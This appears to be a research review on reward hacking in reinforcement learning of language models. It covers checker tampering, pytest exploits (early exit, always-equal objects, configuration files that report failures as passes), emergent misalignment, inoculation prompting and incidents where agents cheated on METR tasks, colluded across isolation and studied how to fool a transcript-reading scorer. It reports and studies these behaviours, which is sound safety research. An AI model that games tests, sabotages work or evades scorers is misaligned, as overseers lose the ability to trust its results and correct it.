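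The proxy reward used in training depends mainly on whether the returned checking function accepts the answer, with a small bonus for formatting. A separate check against the original puzzle gives the true reward, which training never uses. The researchers count an answer as a hack when it earns the proxy reward but fails this check.

Eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO on a puzzle that had a loophole. Without any preparation, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit it. The other six improved at the puzzle, although the loophole was open to them throughout.

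The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve about 16,000 puzzles and kept the 15,599 answers that passed the check, a filter many developers use. Because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, about 1.2% of the retained answers, or roughly 190, were hacks.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. Within 100 steps, hacking began to spread in models that had previously resisted it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked.

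The filter property cannot explain a rise this large on puzzles that a model can often solve. Suppose a model solves a puzzle honestly 40% of the time and tampers 1.2% of the time. If training kept the base model's proportions among successful answers, about 3% of them would involve tampering. In the worst cases, honest performance fell as hacking rose, so the models were replacing honest solutions as well as failures with hacks.

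A comparison run suggests that the 190 hacks caused the change. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero. The model's true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. In this experiment, the pretrained model's prior protected against tampering, and fine-tuning on a small number of hacks removed that protection.

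The proportion of hacks mattered more than their number. The researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, in which hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B then reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every mixture, including the one with only 100 hacks. It had stayed below 20% with 190 hacks among 15,599 examples. The two Qwen models ended at about 19% and 40% with the 5% mixture, and at 45% to 52% with the other two.

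Fine-tuning also affected which exploit the model used. Nearly all the hacks by the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the checking function, as o4-mini had done. All the hacks by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned without such examples, changed the target instead. In one case it tried several sums, concluded that the closest it could get to 57 was 175, and set the target to 175.

That second exploit comes closest to an invention in these experiments, but it differs only slightly from a normal failure, in which a model gives up and reports the nearest answer it has found. Khalifa and colleagues break down hacks by type only for trained models, so their results don't show how often the original model changed the target. The results don't rule out that reinforcement learning found a behaviour with a very low starting probability, but amplification of an existing behaviour is a simpler explanation.

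Some of this behaviour carried over to ordinary programming. The researchers gave the models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, with up to three tests visible. A language model checked the programs that passed the visible tests for hardcoded answers. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human ones. The hardcoding rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before any training to 41% after reinforcement learning. The models had learned to override a checking function, so rewarding one exploit can make a related one more common even if the related one never appears during training.

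### Learning about an exploit from documents

Khalifa and colleagues showed models examples of cheating, whereas *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* tests whether information about an exploit is enough. Its design follows a study of Anthropic's production training and uses three ways to fool pytest, a common Python testing tool. A submission can exit with a success code before any test fails, return an object that compares as equal to everything, or include a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes.

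The researchers gave models this information either by including it in the instructions for each task or by first training them on synthetic documents about the test environment. They then trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 difficult programming problems. All four learned to tamper under both conditions.

When the instructions described the exploits, the pass rate rose on the leaky grader but stayed near zero on the strict one. Instructions that forbade the exploits delayed tampering and made it less common but did not prevent it. When the information about the exploits came from documents, the training instructions did not mention cheating. Models then favoured different exploits, with Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly exiting early and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly using the configuration file.

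The pretrained model's habits therefore give less protection once it knows about a specific exploit. Pytest documentation is on the public web, so a model may learn some of this during ordinary pretraining. But the synthetic documents concentrated this knowledge, and honest attempts at these problems almost never succeeded, so exploits were almost the only way to earn reward. The experiment shows that documents can be enough to start tampering, but it does not measure how often ordinary web text would do so.

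### Predicting when an exploit will take over

Deng and colleagues found that measuring how often a model hacks before training isn't enough to predict when hacking will become common. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes reached onset later than one that hacked less. The simple growth formula above predicts the reverse, but it leaves out honest success, the order of the problems and chance, all of which vary between runs.

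Their simulator, SimHack, tracks behaviour instead of the model's billions of parameters. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It then repeats two steps.

1. Draw a set of attempts for the problems in the current batch, using their stored probabilities.
2. Update the probabilities for every problem. Attempts with above-average reward become more likely, and a set of learned numbers determines how strongly an outcome on one problem affects behaviour on the others.

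The researchers estimated those numbers from ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. To forecast training for the 4-billion-parameter model, they measured its behaviour on each problem before training, then ran the simulator 100 times. They tested the forecasts against ten real runs of each of eight training recipes, which differed in learning rate, number of attempts per problem or order of the problems.

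| Forecast | Median error in the predicted onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator predicted the outcome of other real runs better than five real runs did, probably because the onset of hacking varies a lot from run to run. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate. The researchers count runs that never reach the threshold as reaching it at the last step, so hacking had probably not taken over in any run of that recipe. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs.

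The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose among orders for the training problems. In real runs, the four orders they chose delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average relative to four standard ones. An order that began with easy problems led to early hacking, and they suggest this is because it leaves the hard problems for later, when honest successes are too rare to compete with an exploit.

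The experiments covered two loopholes, tampering and a weak test. In the first, the task instructions say that a function called run_tests will evaluate the program but don't show the function, so a model can write its own version that always passes. In the second, the model earns reward for passing the examples shown in the problem, so it can write a program that returns the right answers only for those examples.

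Weak tests led to a very different result here from the one Zhang reported. At first, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and openly hardcoded answers were much rarer, but hardcoding came to dominate training. One of the problems that contributed most to the spread of hacking had three examples, and the model's program hardcoded the answer to each and returned zero for any other input.

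Most runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.001, which is probably too weak to stop either exploit. Deng and colleagues tested only one family of models, and each forecast used the same pool of problems as the runs it was based on. Their simulator also needs a reliable detector of hacking, so it cannot predict an exploit that nobody knows how to recognize.

### Weak tests, tampering and how widely an exploit works

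| Experiment | Exploit | Kind | Where it works | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Wrong program that the original tests accept | Weak tests | Usually one task | Share stayed flat |
| Deng and colleagues, visible examples | Hardcoded answers to the examples | Weak tests | Almost any task, with different answers | Came to dominate |
| Deng and colleagues, hidden test function | A test function written by the model | Tampering | Any task | Came to dominate under most recipes |
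| Khalifa and colleagues | Rewritten check or changed target | Tampering | Any puzzle | Spread in two of eight models, and in others after contaminated fine-tuning |
| *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* | Three ways to fool pytest | Tampering | Any task | Spread in all four models |

Tampering spread in at least some models in every experiment that allowed it. However, every tampering exploit here also works on any task, so these results can't separate the effect of tampering from the effect of how many tasks an exploit works on. Hardcoding answers exploits weak tests rather than tampering, and it still spread, which suggests that the number of tasks matters. Copying the expected answers earns reward on almost every exercise that shows them, while a bug that happens to pass three tests helps on only one exercise.

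Training is also more likely to find an exploit that works on every task. If a model tampers once in 10,000 attempts regardless of the task, a run of 50,000 attempts should include about five examples, and each makes tampering more likely on other tasks. If a bug exists in only one of 250 tasks and the model exploits it once in 10,000 attempts at that task, the same run will probably never produce the exploit, because the task gets only about 200 attempts.

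### Wrong answers that many problems accept

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose that whether an exploit is inherited or amplified depends on how many tasks it works on. Their workshop paper studies a two-layer model with 101,706 parameters that learned single-digit multiplication. The model was small enough for them to calculate the exact probability of every possible answer at every step of training.

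The model answered 64 multiplication problems, each with one of the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. For every problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one specific wrong answer. The experiment varied the fraction of problems that shared the same accepted wrong answer, called that answer's *universality*, from 1/64 to 1. The grader's error rate stayed constant because it always accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem.

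Their explanation depends on how training subtracts an average from each reward. If V is the model's current pass rate, a wrong answer earns 1 − V more than average on a problem that accepts it and V less than average on a problem that rejects it. When a network shares its parameters across problems, the updates from both kinds of problem act on the same weights.

Suppose the model passes 60% of the time and is equally likely to give a certain wrong answer on each of the 64 problems. Each problem where the grader accepts that answer pushes its probability up by 0.4 units, and each problem where the grader rejects it pushes it down by 0.6. If the grader accepts it on 16 problems, the net push is 16 × 0.4 − 48 × 0.6, or −22.4. If the grader accepts it on all 64, the net push is +25.6. The net push is zero when the grader accepts it on 60% of the problems, the same as the pass rate.

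In general, the push is proportional to

u_eff − V

where u_eff is the share of the model's probability for the wrong answer that falls on problems that accept it. Problems count for more in this share if an update on them has a stronger effect on the problem in question. As the pass rate rises during training, the threshold rises too, so training can strengthen an exploit early on and weaken it later.

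Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 0.128 of the model's rewarded answers, averaged over problems, a share Li and colleagues call the *hack fraction*. After training, the hack fraction was 0.025 and true accuracy was 0.974 when each wrong answer worked on a single problem. When one wrong answer worked on all of them, the hack fraction was 0.160 and true accuracy was 0.840. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, it made almost no difference whether a wrong answer worked on one problem or all of them, which supports the explanation based on shared parameters.

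The average of 0.160 is weak evidence of amplification. It comes from ten runs, with a standard error of 0.050, and one run reached 0.56. The median was 0.11, slightly below the starting value. The evidence was much clearer at three times the learning rate, where the hack fraction increased in all ten runs, by 0.600 on average. Training with GRPO on sampled answers also raised the hack fraction by 0.663.

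The learning rate also affected exploits that work on only one problem. Training made them rarer in all ten runs at the three lowest rates, but more common in all ten at the two highest, where accuracy also collapsed. The number of problems an exploit works on therefore influenced the result at every rate where training was stable, but it did not alone determine whether hacking rose or fell.

The formula also covers only the effect of giving the same wrong answer on different problems, and other effects of shared parameters were about as large. Its predicted direction matched the exact calculation for 70% of individual problems, somewhat better than chance, and for 26 of 28 averages over problems.

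### Does this explain the conflicting results?

Li and colleagues suggest that Zhang's wrong programs were specific to individual tasks, while the tampering studied by Khalifa and colleagues worked on every task. They present this as an untested hypothesis, since nobody has estimated u_eff for either experiment. Their theory also predicts that exploits that work on few tasks should become rarer, whereas Zhang found that their share held steady.

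Differences between the tasks might explain this. In the multiplication model, any of the 100 answers can appear on any problem, so a wrong answer accepted on only one problem is rejected on many others. A faulty program for counting vowels would hardly ever appear as an answer to a sorting exercise, so training on other tasks would not make it less likely. Training would then affect each task's errors almost separately, much like the separate copies of the network. This would bring Zhang's finding closer to the theory, but the explanation needs testing on a real language model.

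The theory implies that developers can't judge a repair to their tests only by the number of errors it removes. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model that had picked up both one wrong answer accepted on every problem and a different wrong answer for each problem. They compared two repairs that each removed 64 accepted errors from the tests. Accuracy was 0.987 after removing the shared error and 0.909 after removing the separate ones. At a learning rate three times higher, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

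### A KL penalty can bring exploits back

In the same model, a KL penalty does not always reduce reward hacking. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training without a penalty lowered the hack fraction by 0.104. A penalty of β = 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its original value, as the filter property predicts, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

Some of this loss probably comes from ordinary failures. At β = 0.3, the posterior policy multiplies the base model's odds of giving an accepted answer by only 28. If the base model gives an accepted answer 2% of the time, the posterior policy still fails on almost two-thirds of attempts. The rest of the loss comes from exploits that training would otherwise have removed.

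A KL penalty pulls the model toward the base model's mixture of honest and exploitative answers, whether training would have improved that mixture or made it worse. The penalty should help against an exploit that works on almost every task, such as rewriting the test function, because unpenalized training tends to amplify such exploits. But it also preserves scattered errors that training would suppress. A coding environment can contain both, so a single value of β may reduce tampering while keeping ordinary bugs that happen to pass the tests.

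## Does rewarding exploits change the kind of author the model imitates?

Training on one exploit can make related exploits more common on tasks where the model never tried them. In some experiments the effect was broader, and models that learned to cheat on coding tests also became more likely to deceive people or sabotage their work. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

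One explanation is that pretraining on web text, which comes from many kinds of writers, teaches a model to infer from the first few lines who is probably writing, because this helps it predict the rest. If training then rewards text that honest writers seldom produce, the model may give more weight to the writers who do produce it, and so become more likely to produce the other things they tend to write.

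### An update over authors

Suppose the base model is a mixture of authors. Each author a has a weight w(a) and writes each text y with probability p_a(y), so

π0(y) = Σ w(a) p_a(y)

where the sum runs over authors. Putting this mixture into the posterior formula for penalized training gives a mixture of the same authors with new weights:

w*(a) = w(a) Z_a / Z, where Z_a = Σ p_a(y) exp( r(y)/β )

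Z_a is the average exponentiated reward over one author's texts, and Z is the same average over all the base model's texts. An author's weight increases whenever Z_a is larger than Z. Each author's output also shifts toward texts with higher reward.

For example, suppose a coding task has faulty tests that no honest program can pass, and β is small enough that failures almost disappear. Each author's weight then changes in proportion to how often that author writes the exploit.

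| Author | Starting weight | Chance of writing the exploit | Weight after one task | Weight after two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 90% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.1% |
| Corner-cutter | 9% | 5% | 60.8% | 35.9% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 20% | 27.0% | 63.9% |

The saboteur's weight rises from 1% to 64% after two tasks, although nobody rewarded sabotage. By the same arithmetic, the shift is much smaller when a task can be solved honestly than when it is impossible. If the careful programmer solves a task honestly 40% of the time and the other two solve it 30% of the time, the saboteur's weight rises only from 1% to 1.3%.

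The formula for the new weights is a theorem about mixtures, but applying it to a language model is an analogy in three respects. First, any distribution can be split into a mixture in many ways, and the theorem holds for all of them, so it doesn't show whether a network represents anything like these three programmers. Second, the posterior formula treats each prompt separately, so the optimal policy for the coding task leaves the base model's answers to unrelated questions unchanged. Emergent misalignment requires the network to share one set of author weights across prompts, which is an assumption about how networks generalize. The last column of the table also assumes this, because it carries the weights over from one task to the next. Third, real training may stop far from the optimum.

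### What conditioning on high reward selects

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) set out the general idea before these experiments. It treats a pretrained model as a predictor of what a data-collection process would record. Given some text, the model infers what state of the world probably produced it and predicts what would come next. Prompting a model conditions it in this way. Hubinger and his colleagues count fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as another way to condition a model, though they are unsure whether prediction is the best description of a model after RLHF.

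The model's inferences depend on what it already knows. In their example, a model that reads that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area might conclude that he wanted to be near his family. A model that knew he grew up there might instead infer that he left because of an earthquake.

Developers can condition the model only on recorded observations, which can be faked. A camera pointed at a diamond shows the same picture if a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing image of it in front of the lens. A passed test suite can mislead in the same way. Rewarding a pass selects the most likely source of passing code under the base model, and when a task has no honest solution, that source may be someone who cheats. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about cases where the model predicts the output of other AI systems, which could be malicious.

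They also doubt that a capable model represents only an author. People's writing depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor has to model those too. An exploit could therefore suggest a dishonest programmer, or an honest one in a security exercise whose purpose is to break the tests. Which one the model infers could depend on the prompt.

### Anthropic's experiment

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested both possibilities in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a pretrained model three ways to fool a test suite, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those exploits worked.

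The documents helped the model find the exploits. Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover the exploits without documents or prompts (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026, *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*).

Misalignment scores rose when the model learned to hack. The model reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The synthetic documents had not raised these scores before reinforcement learning began.

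Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the exploits were acceptable. The last, called *inoculation prompting*, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the models still hacked more than 99% of the time.

The three-author example shows the same pattern. Suppose the prompt permits the exploit, so the careful programmer uses it half the time and the other two use it 60% of the time. After one rewarded exploit, the careful programmer still has 88.2% of the weight and the saboteur has 1.2%. All three use the exploit at similar rates, so it is weak evidence about which of them is writing.

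### Where inoculation prompting came from

Two groups developed the technique for supervised fine-tuning in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned only the trait that the prompt did not mention. It later answered in English but still often used capitals.

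Tan and colleagues then used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment on all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. They suggest that the model treats the data as evidence of malice, and that because the prompt already accounts for this malice, training changes the model's general character less.

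They also tested whether the prompt works through what the model knows about a character. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than the instruction to use capitals. Learned associations can therefore inoculate, but not consistently.

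Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model only on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Across their experiments, prompts that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to protect against it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

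Small changes in wording mattered, however. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to elicit the bad behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. An instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" elicited more of it.

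### Mixed results from independent tests

Three groups tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models.

| Test | Models | Did hacking spread to wider misalignment? | Did inoculation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, 7 to 120 billion parameters | Inconsistently | No clear benefit |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5 | Almost not at all | Not tested; prompts forbidding hacks made no difference |

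In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave their model 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described the exploits in the prompt. This setup is close to the impossible task in the example. Misalignment rose when hacking began, but not in runs that never learned to hack. With an inoculation prompt, the models still hacked but scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to hack.

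They then tried to teach the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model afterwards spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own hacks. After reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

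Documents did steer generalization when they created a new association. When about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, models that learned to hack also gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could add an association but could not override the existing one between hacking and bad character, which pretraining presumably instilled. In terms of the mixture, the documents changed the model's stated opinion of hackers but not the association that training acted on. Jose and Stastny tested only one model, and their documents were a tiny fraction of its pretraining text.

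Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, found in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that hacking was easy to reproduce but misalignment was not. In runs where the model had learned exploits from documents, misalignment rates averaged 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from one test, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. In that test, a model can frame a colleague for a violation to expand its own role.

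In their inoculation experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with each of six versions of the prompt. The model learned to hack in all six runs, and misalignment on two of the tests was highest with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the technique, because all six runs used a KL penalty of β = 0.02, and the team later found more misalignment without a penalty.

With the KL penalty set to β = 0.02, models hacked about as often as without it, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty covers the reasoning as well as the code, so a model may incur a smaller penalty by keeping its reasoning ordinary and changing only the few tokens that contain the exploit. If so, a model trained with the penalty can still sound like the original author while behaving differently. Golechha and colleagues compared only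 a couple of pairs of runs and don't claim to have established the cause.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding environments, without documents or a KL penalty. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking. In one environment it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. Yet on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, both trained models scored close to zero, apart from one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. Supervised fine-tuning did make both models broadly misaligned, so they were capable of it.

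The two researchers also tried the reverse of inoculation by adding a prompt, partway through training, saying that reward hacking was unsafe and never acceptable. The author account predicts that this would increase misalignment, because only a defiant author would keep hacking. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, and misalignment did not change. But the model was already hacking often when they added the prompt, which may have left little for training to update.

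Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned useful tricks rather than a general character. A commenter on their post claimed that several earlier attempts to produce misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published results overstate how often such attempts succeed.

### Does inoculation stop the hacking itself?

Reducing wider misalignment is a different goal from stopping a model from hacking once it no longer has permission. Khalifa and colleagues tested this second goal with Countdown puzzles in which a model could rewrite the checking function. Inoculated models hacked nearly 100% of the time in training and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction permitting it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews later work and describes the protection against hacking in reinforcement learning as only partial. It also notes that Anthropic's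 risk reports describe using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* adds that complex traits may need detailed prompts. That would make the method less useful against exploits that developers have not anticipated.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

The author account leaves open when a trait learned under one prompt should appear under others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a model's *default persona*, the helpful assistant it plays when a prompt gives it no other role, influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that a special role such as a playful mentor adds an influence limited to that role. If so, a behaviour learned under a prompt that resembles the default should spread to other prompts, because training changes the shared influence, but one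 learned under a more distant role should spread less, because training mainly changes the influence specific to that role.

To test this, they fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, including reward hacking and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 trained models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The farther a prompt moved them, the more closely the learned behaviour stayed tied to that prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

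They also reduced the distance directly by using ordinary web text to train the model to respond under the playful-mentor prompt as it would by default. They then taught it to reward hack under that prompt. Without the first step, hacking was 18.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under others, but with it the gap disappeared.

Their remedy, *persona-preserving regularization*, applies a KL penalty under the default prompt while the model earns its reward under a different training prompt:

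maximize E[R] under the training prompt − w KL(π‖π0) under the default prompt

An ordinary KL penalty applies under the training prompt, where it also limits the improvement developers want. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a second penalty on Qwen3-4B, using GRPO and a weight of 0.05 for both. Their grader accepted any test function the model wrote, as long as it ran without an error. The training prompt described the model as a programmer, except in the inoculation runs, where it encouraged hacking.

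| Method | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Hacking, programmer prompt | Hacking, default prompt | Hacking, prompt forbidding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 41.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

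Persona-preserving regularization nearly eliminated hacking and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Its advantage over the ordinary penalty is less certain, because accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher across the four test prompts but results varied by up to about 4 points from run to run. The experiment used one small model and one loophole.

The hacking results also do not fully match the theory. If the penalty protects the shared persona and leaves the local one free to change, hacking should have survived under the programmer prompt. It did survive in supervised fine-tuning, where the same kind of regularization confined hacking to the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning differs because the model has to discover the exploit, and a penalty on the default persona makes discovery less likely. Another explanation, which does not involve personas, is that the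 programmer and default prompts may be similar enough that a penalty under one restrains behaviour under both.

### Explanations that need no author

Besides the idea that the prompt explains away malice, Tan and colleagues offer another, simpler account of inoculation. If the prompt already makes a behaviour likely, the training text is less surprising, so training changes the model less. This also explains the Spanish example, where there is no malicious character to infer.

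The two accounts predict different amounts of change. If a network gave each author an adjustable score that sets its weight, rewarding a text would push that score by an amount proportional to

w(a | y) − w(a)

where w(a | y) is the author's weight after the text is taken as evidence. In the example, the push on the saboteur's score is 0.26 without permission and 0.002 with it. If the network had just one score for the exploit, the push would be proportional to 1 − p, where p is the exploit's current probability. Permission raises p from 0.7% to about 51%, so the push would only halve. Small effects on wider behaviour with large effects on hacking would therefore favour the author account, but none of these experiments measured the updates this way.

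Another possibility is that training ties behaviour to the prompt, regardless of the prompt's content, so removing the prompt removes part of the behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that fixed training prompts can have this effect on both wanted and unwanted traits. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than instructions to hack, and Tan and colleagues found that a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention faulty code did not reduce misalignment.

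Shared parameters can also spread behaviour without the model imitating any kind of author. In the small multiplication model that Li and colleagues studied, a wrong answer spread because the model used the same weights for many problems. A language model's tendency to exploit tests could spread across coding tasks in the same way, and this may be all that happened to Yudelson and Ivanov's models. Shared coding skills less easily explain why a model would frame a colleague, or why one sentence in the training prompt would prevent the framing while the hacking continued.

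There is some direct evidence of a change in character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini mentioned other personas in its reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy", on far more prompts when rewarded for incorrect advice than when rewarded for correct advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened internal features linked to deception and manipulation. Artificially strengthening single features in aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

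Their other result is harder to explain as a simple update over authors. Fine-tuning on human-written documents associated with these features did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did. If any text by a bad author raised that author's weight everywhere, the documents should have caused misalignment too. The update may therefore be specific to the assistant character. This would fit the account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), in which pretraining teaches a model many characters and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant.

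The induced character may not be coherent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent it will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared the questionnaire answers models gave in different roles, and proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. Reweighting a fixed set of authors could not represent that damage, because the authors themselves would be getting worse.

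## What do tests and incidents of frontier models show about the strength of the prior?

In laboratory studies, researchers can measure a model before and after reinforcement learning, as Anthropic did when it studied misalignment in its own coding environments. Outsiders can test only the final version of the most capable commercial models. Developers mostly don't publish the rewards they used, the strength of any KL penalty or how often the base model cheated, and nobody has trained a comparable model without pretraining.

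A cheating rate alone is therefore weak evidence about the prior. At the optimum of KL-penalized training, the odds of cheating against honest success depend on both the base model's odds and the extra reward for cheating. Suppose a finished model cheats as often as it succeeds honestly. Its base model could have cheated once for every 1,000 honest successes, with an extra reward of 6.9β for cheating, or once for every million, with an extra reward of 13.8β. Tests of the finished model cannot distinguish these cases. Without a KL penalty, the final odds depend on how long training lasted and which exploits the model happened to find, and outsiders rarely know that either.

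### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates a *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

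| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and its tasks cannot give reliable estimates anywhere near 270 hours. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.)

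METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret test suite. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Both times the model took information from the grading process without rewriting the grader, so these exploits fall somewhere between hardcoding an answer and overwriting the tests.

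When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, which implies that the model cheated in every attempt at them. The posterior formula predicts something similar, because exploits make up the largest share of successes on tasks the base model almost never solves honestly. But a long task also gives a model more time to find a bug, and METR adds that its prompts and exact task wording can affect how often models cheat. The higher cheating rate could reflect a weaker prior, a better ability to find bugs, or training graders that let more exploits through.

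### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

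Much of the misbehaviour began with tasks that no agent could complete as instructed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into using the intended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to pass and worked out how to generate the expected answers. However, they concluded from a paper about the benchmark that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. They then put a great deal of effort into learning how this scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI did not use a scorer that read transcripts, so the answers they already had would have earned full marks.

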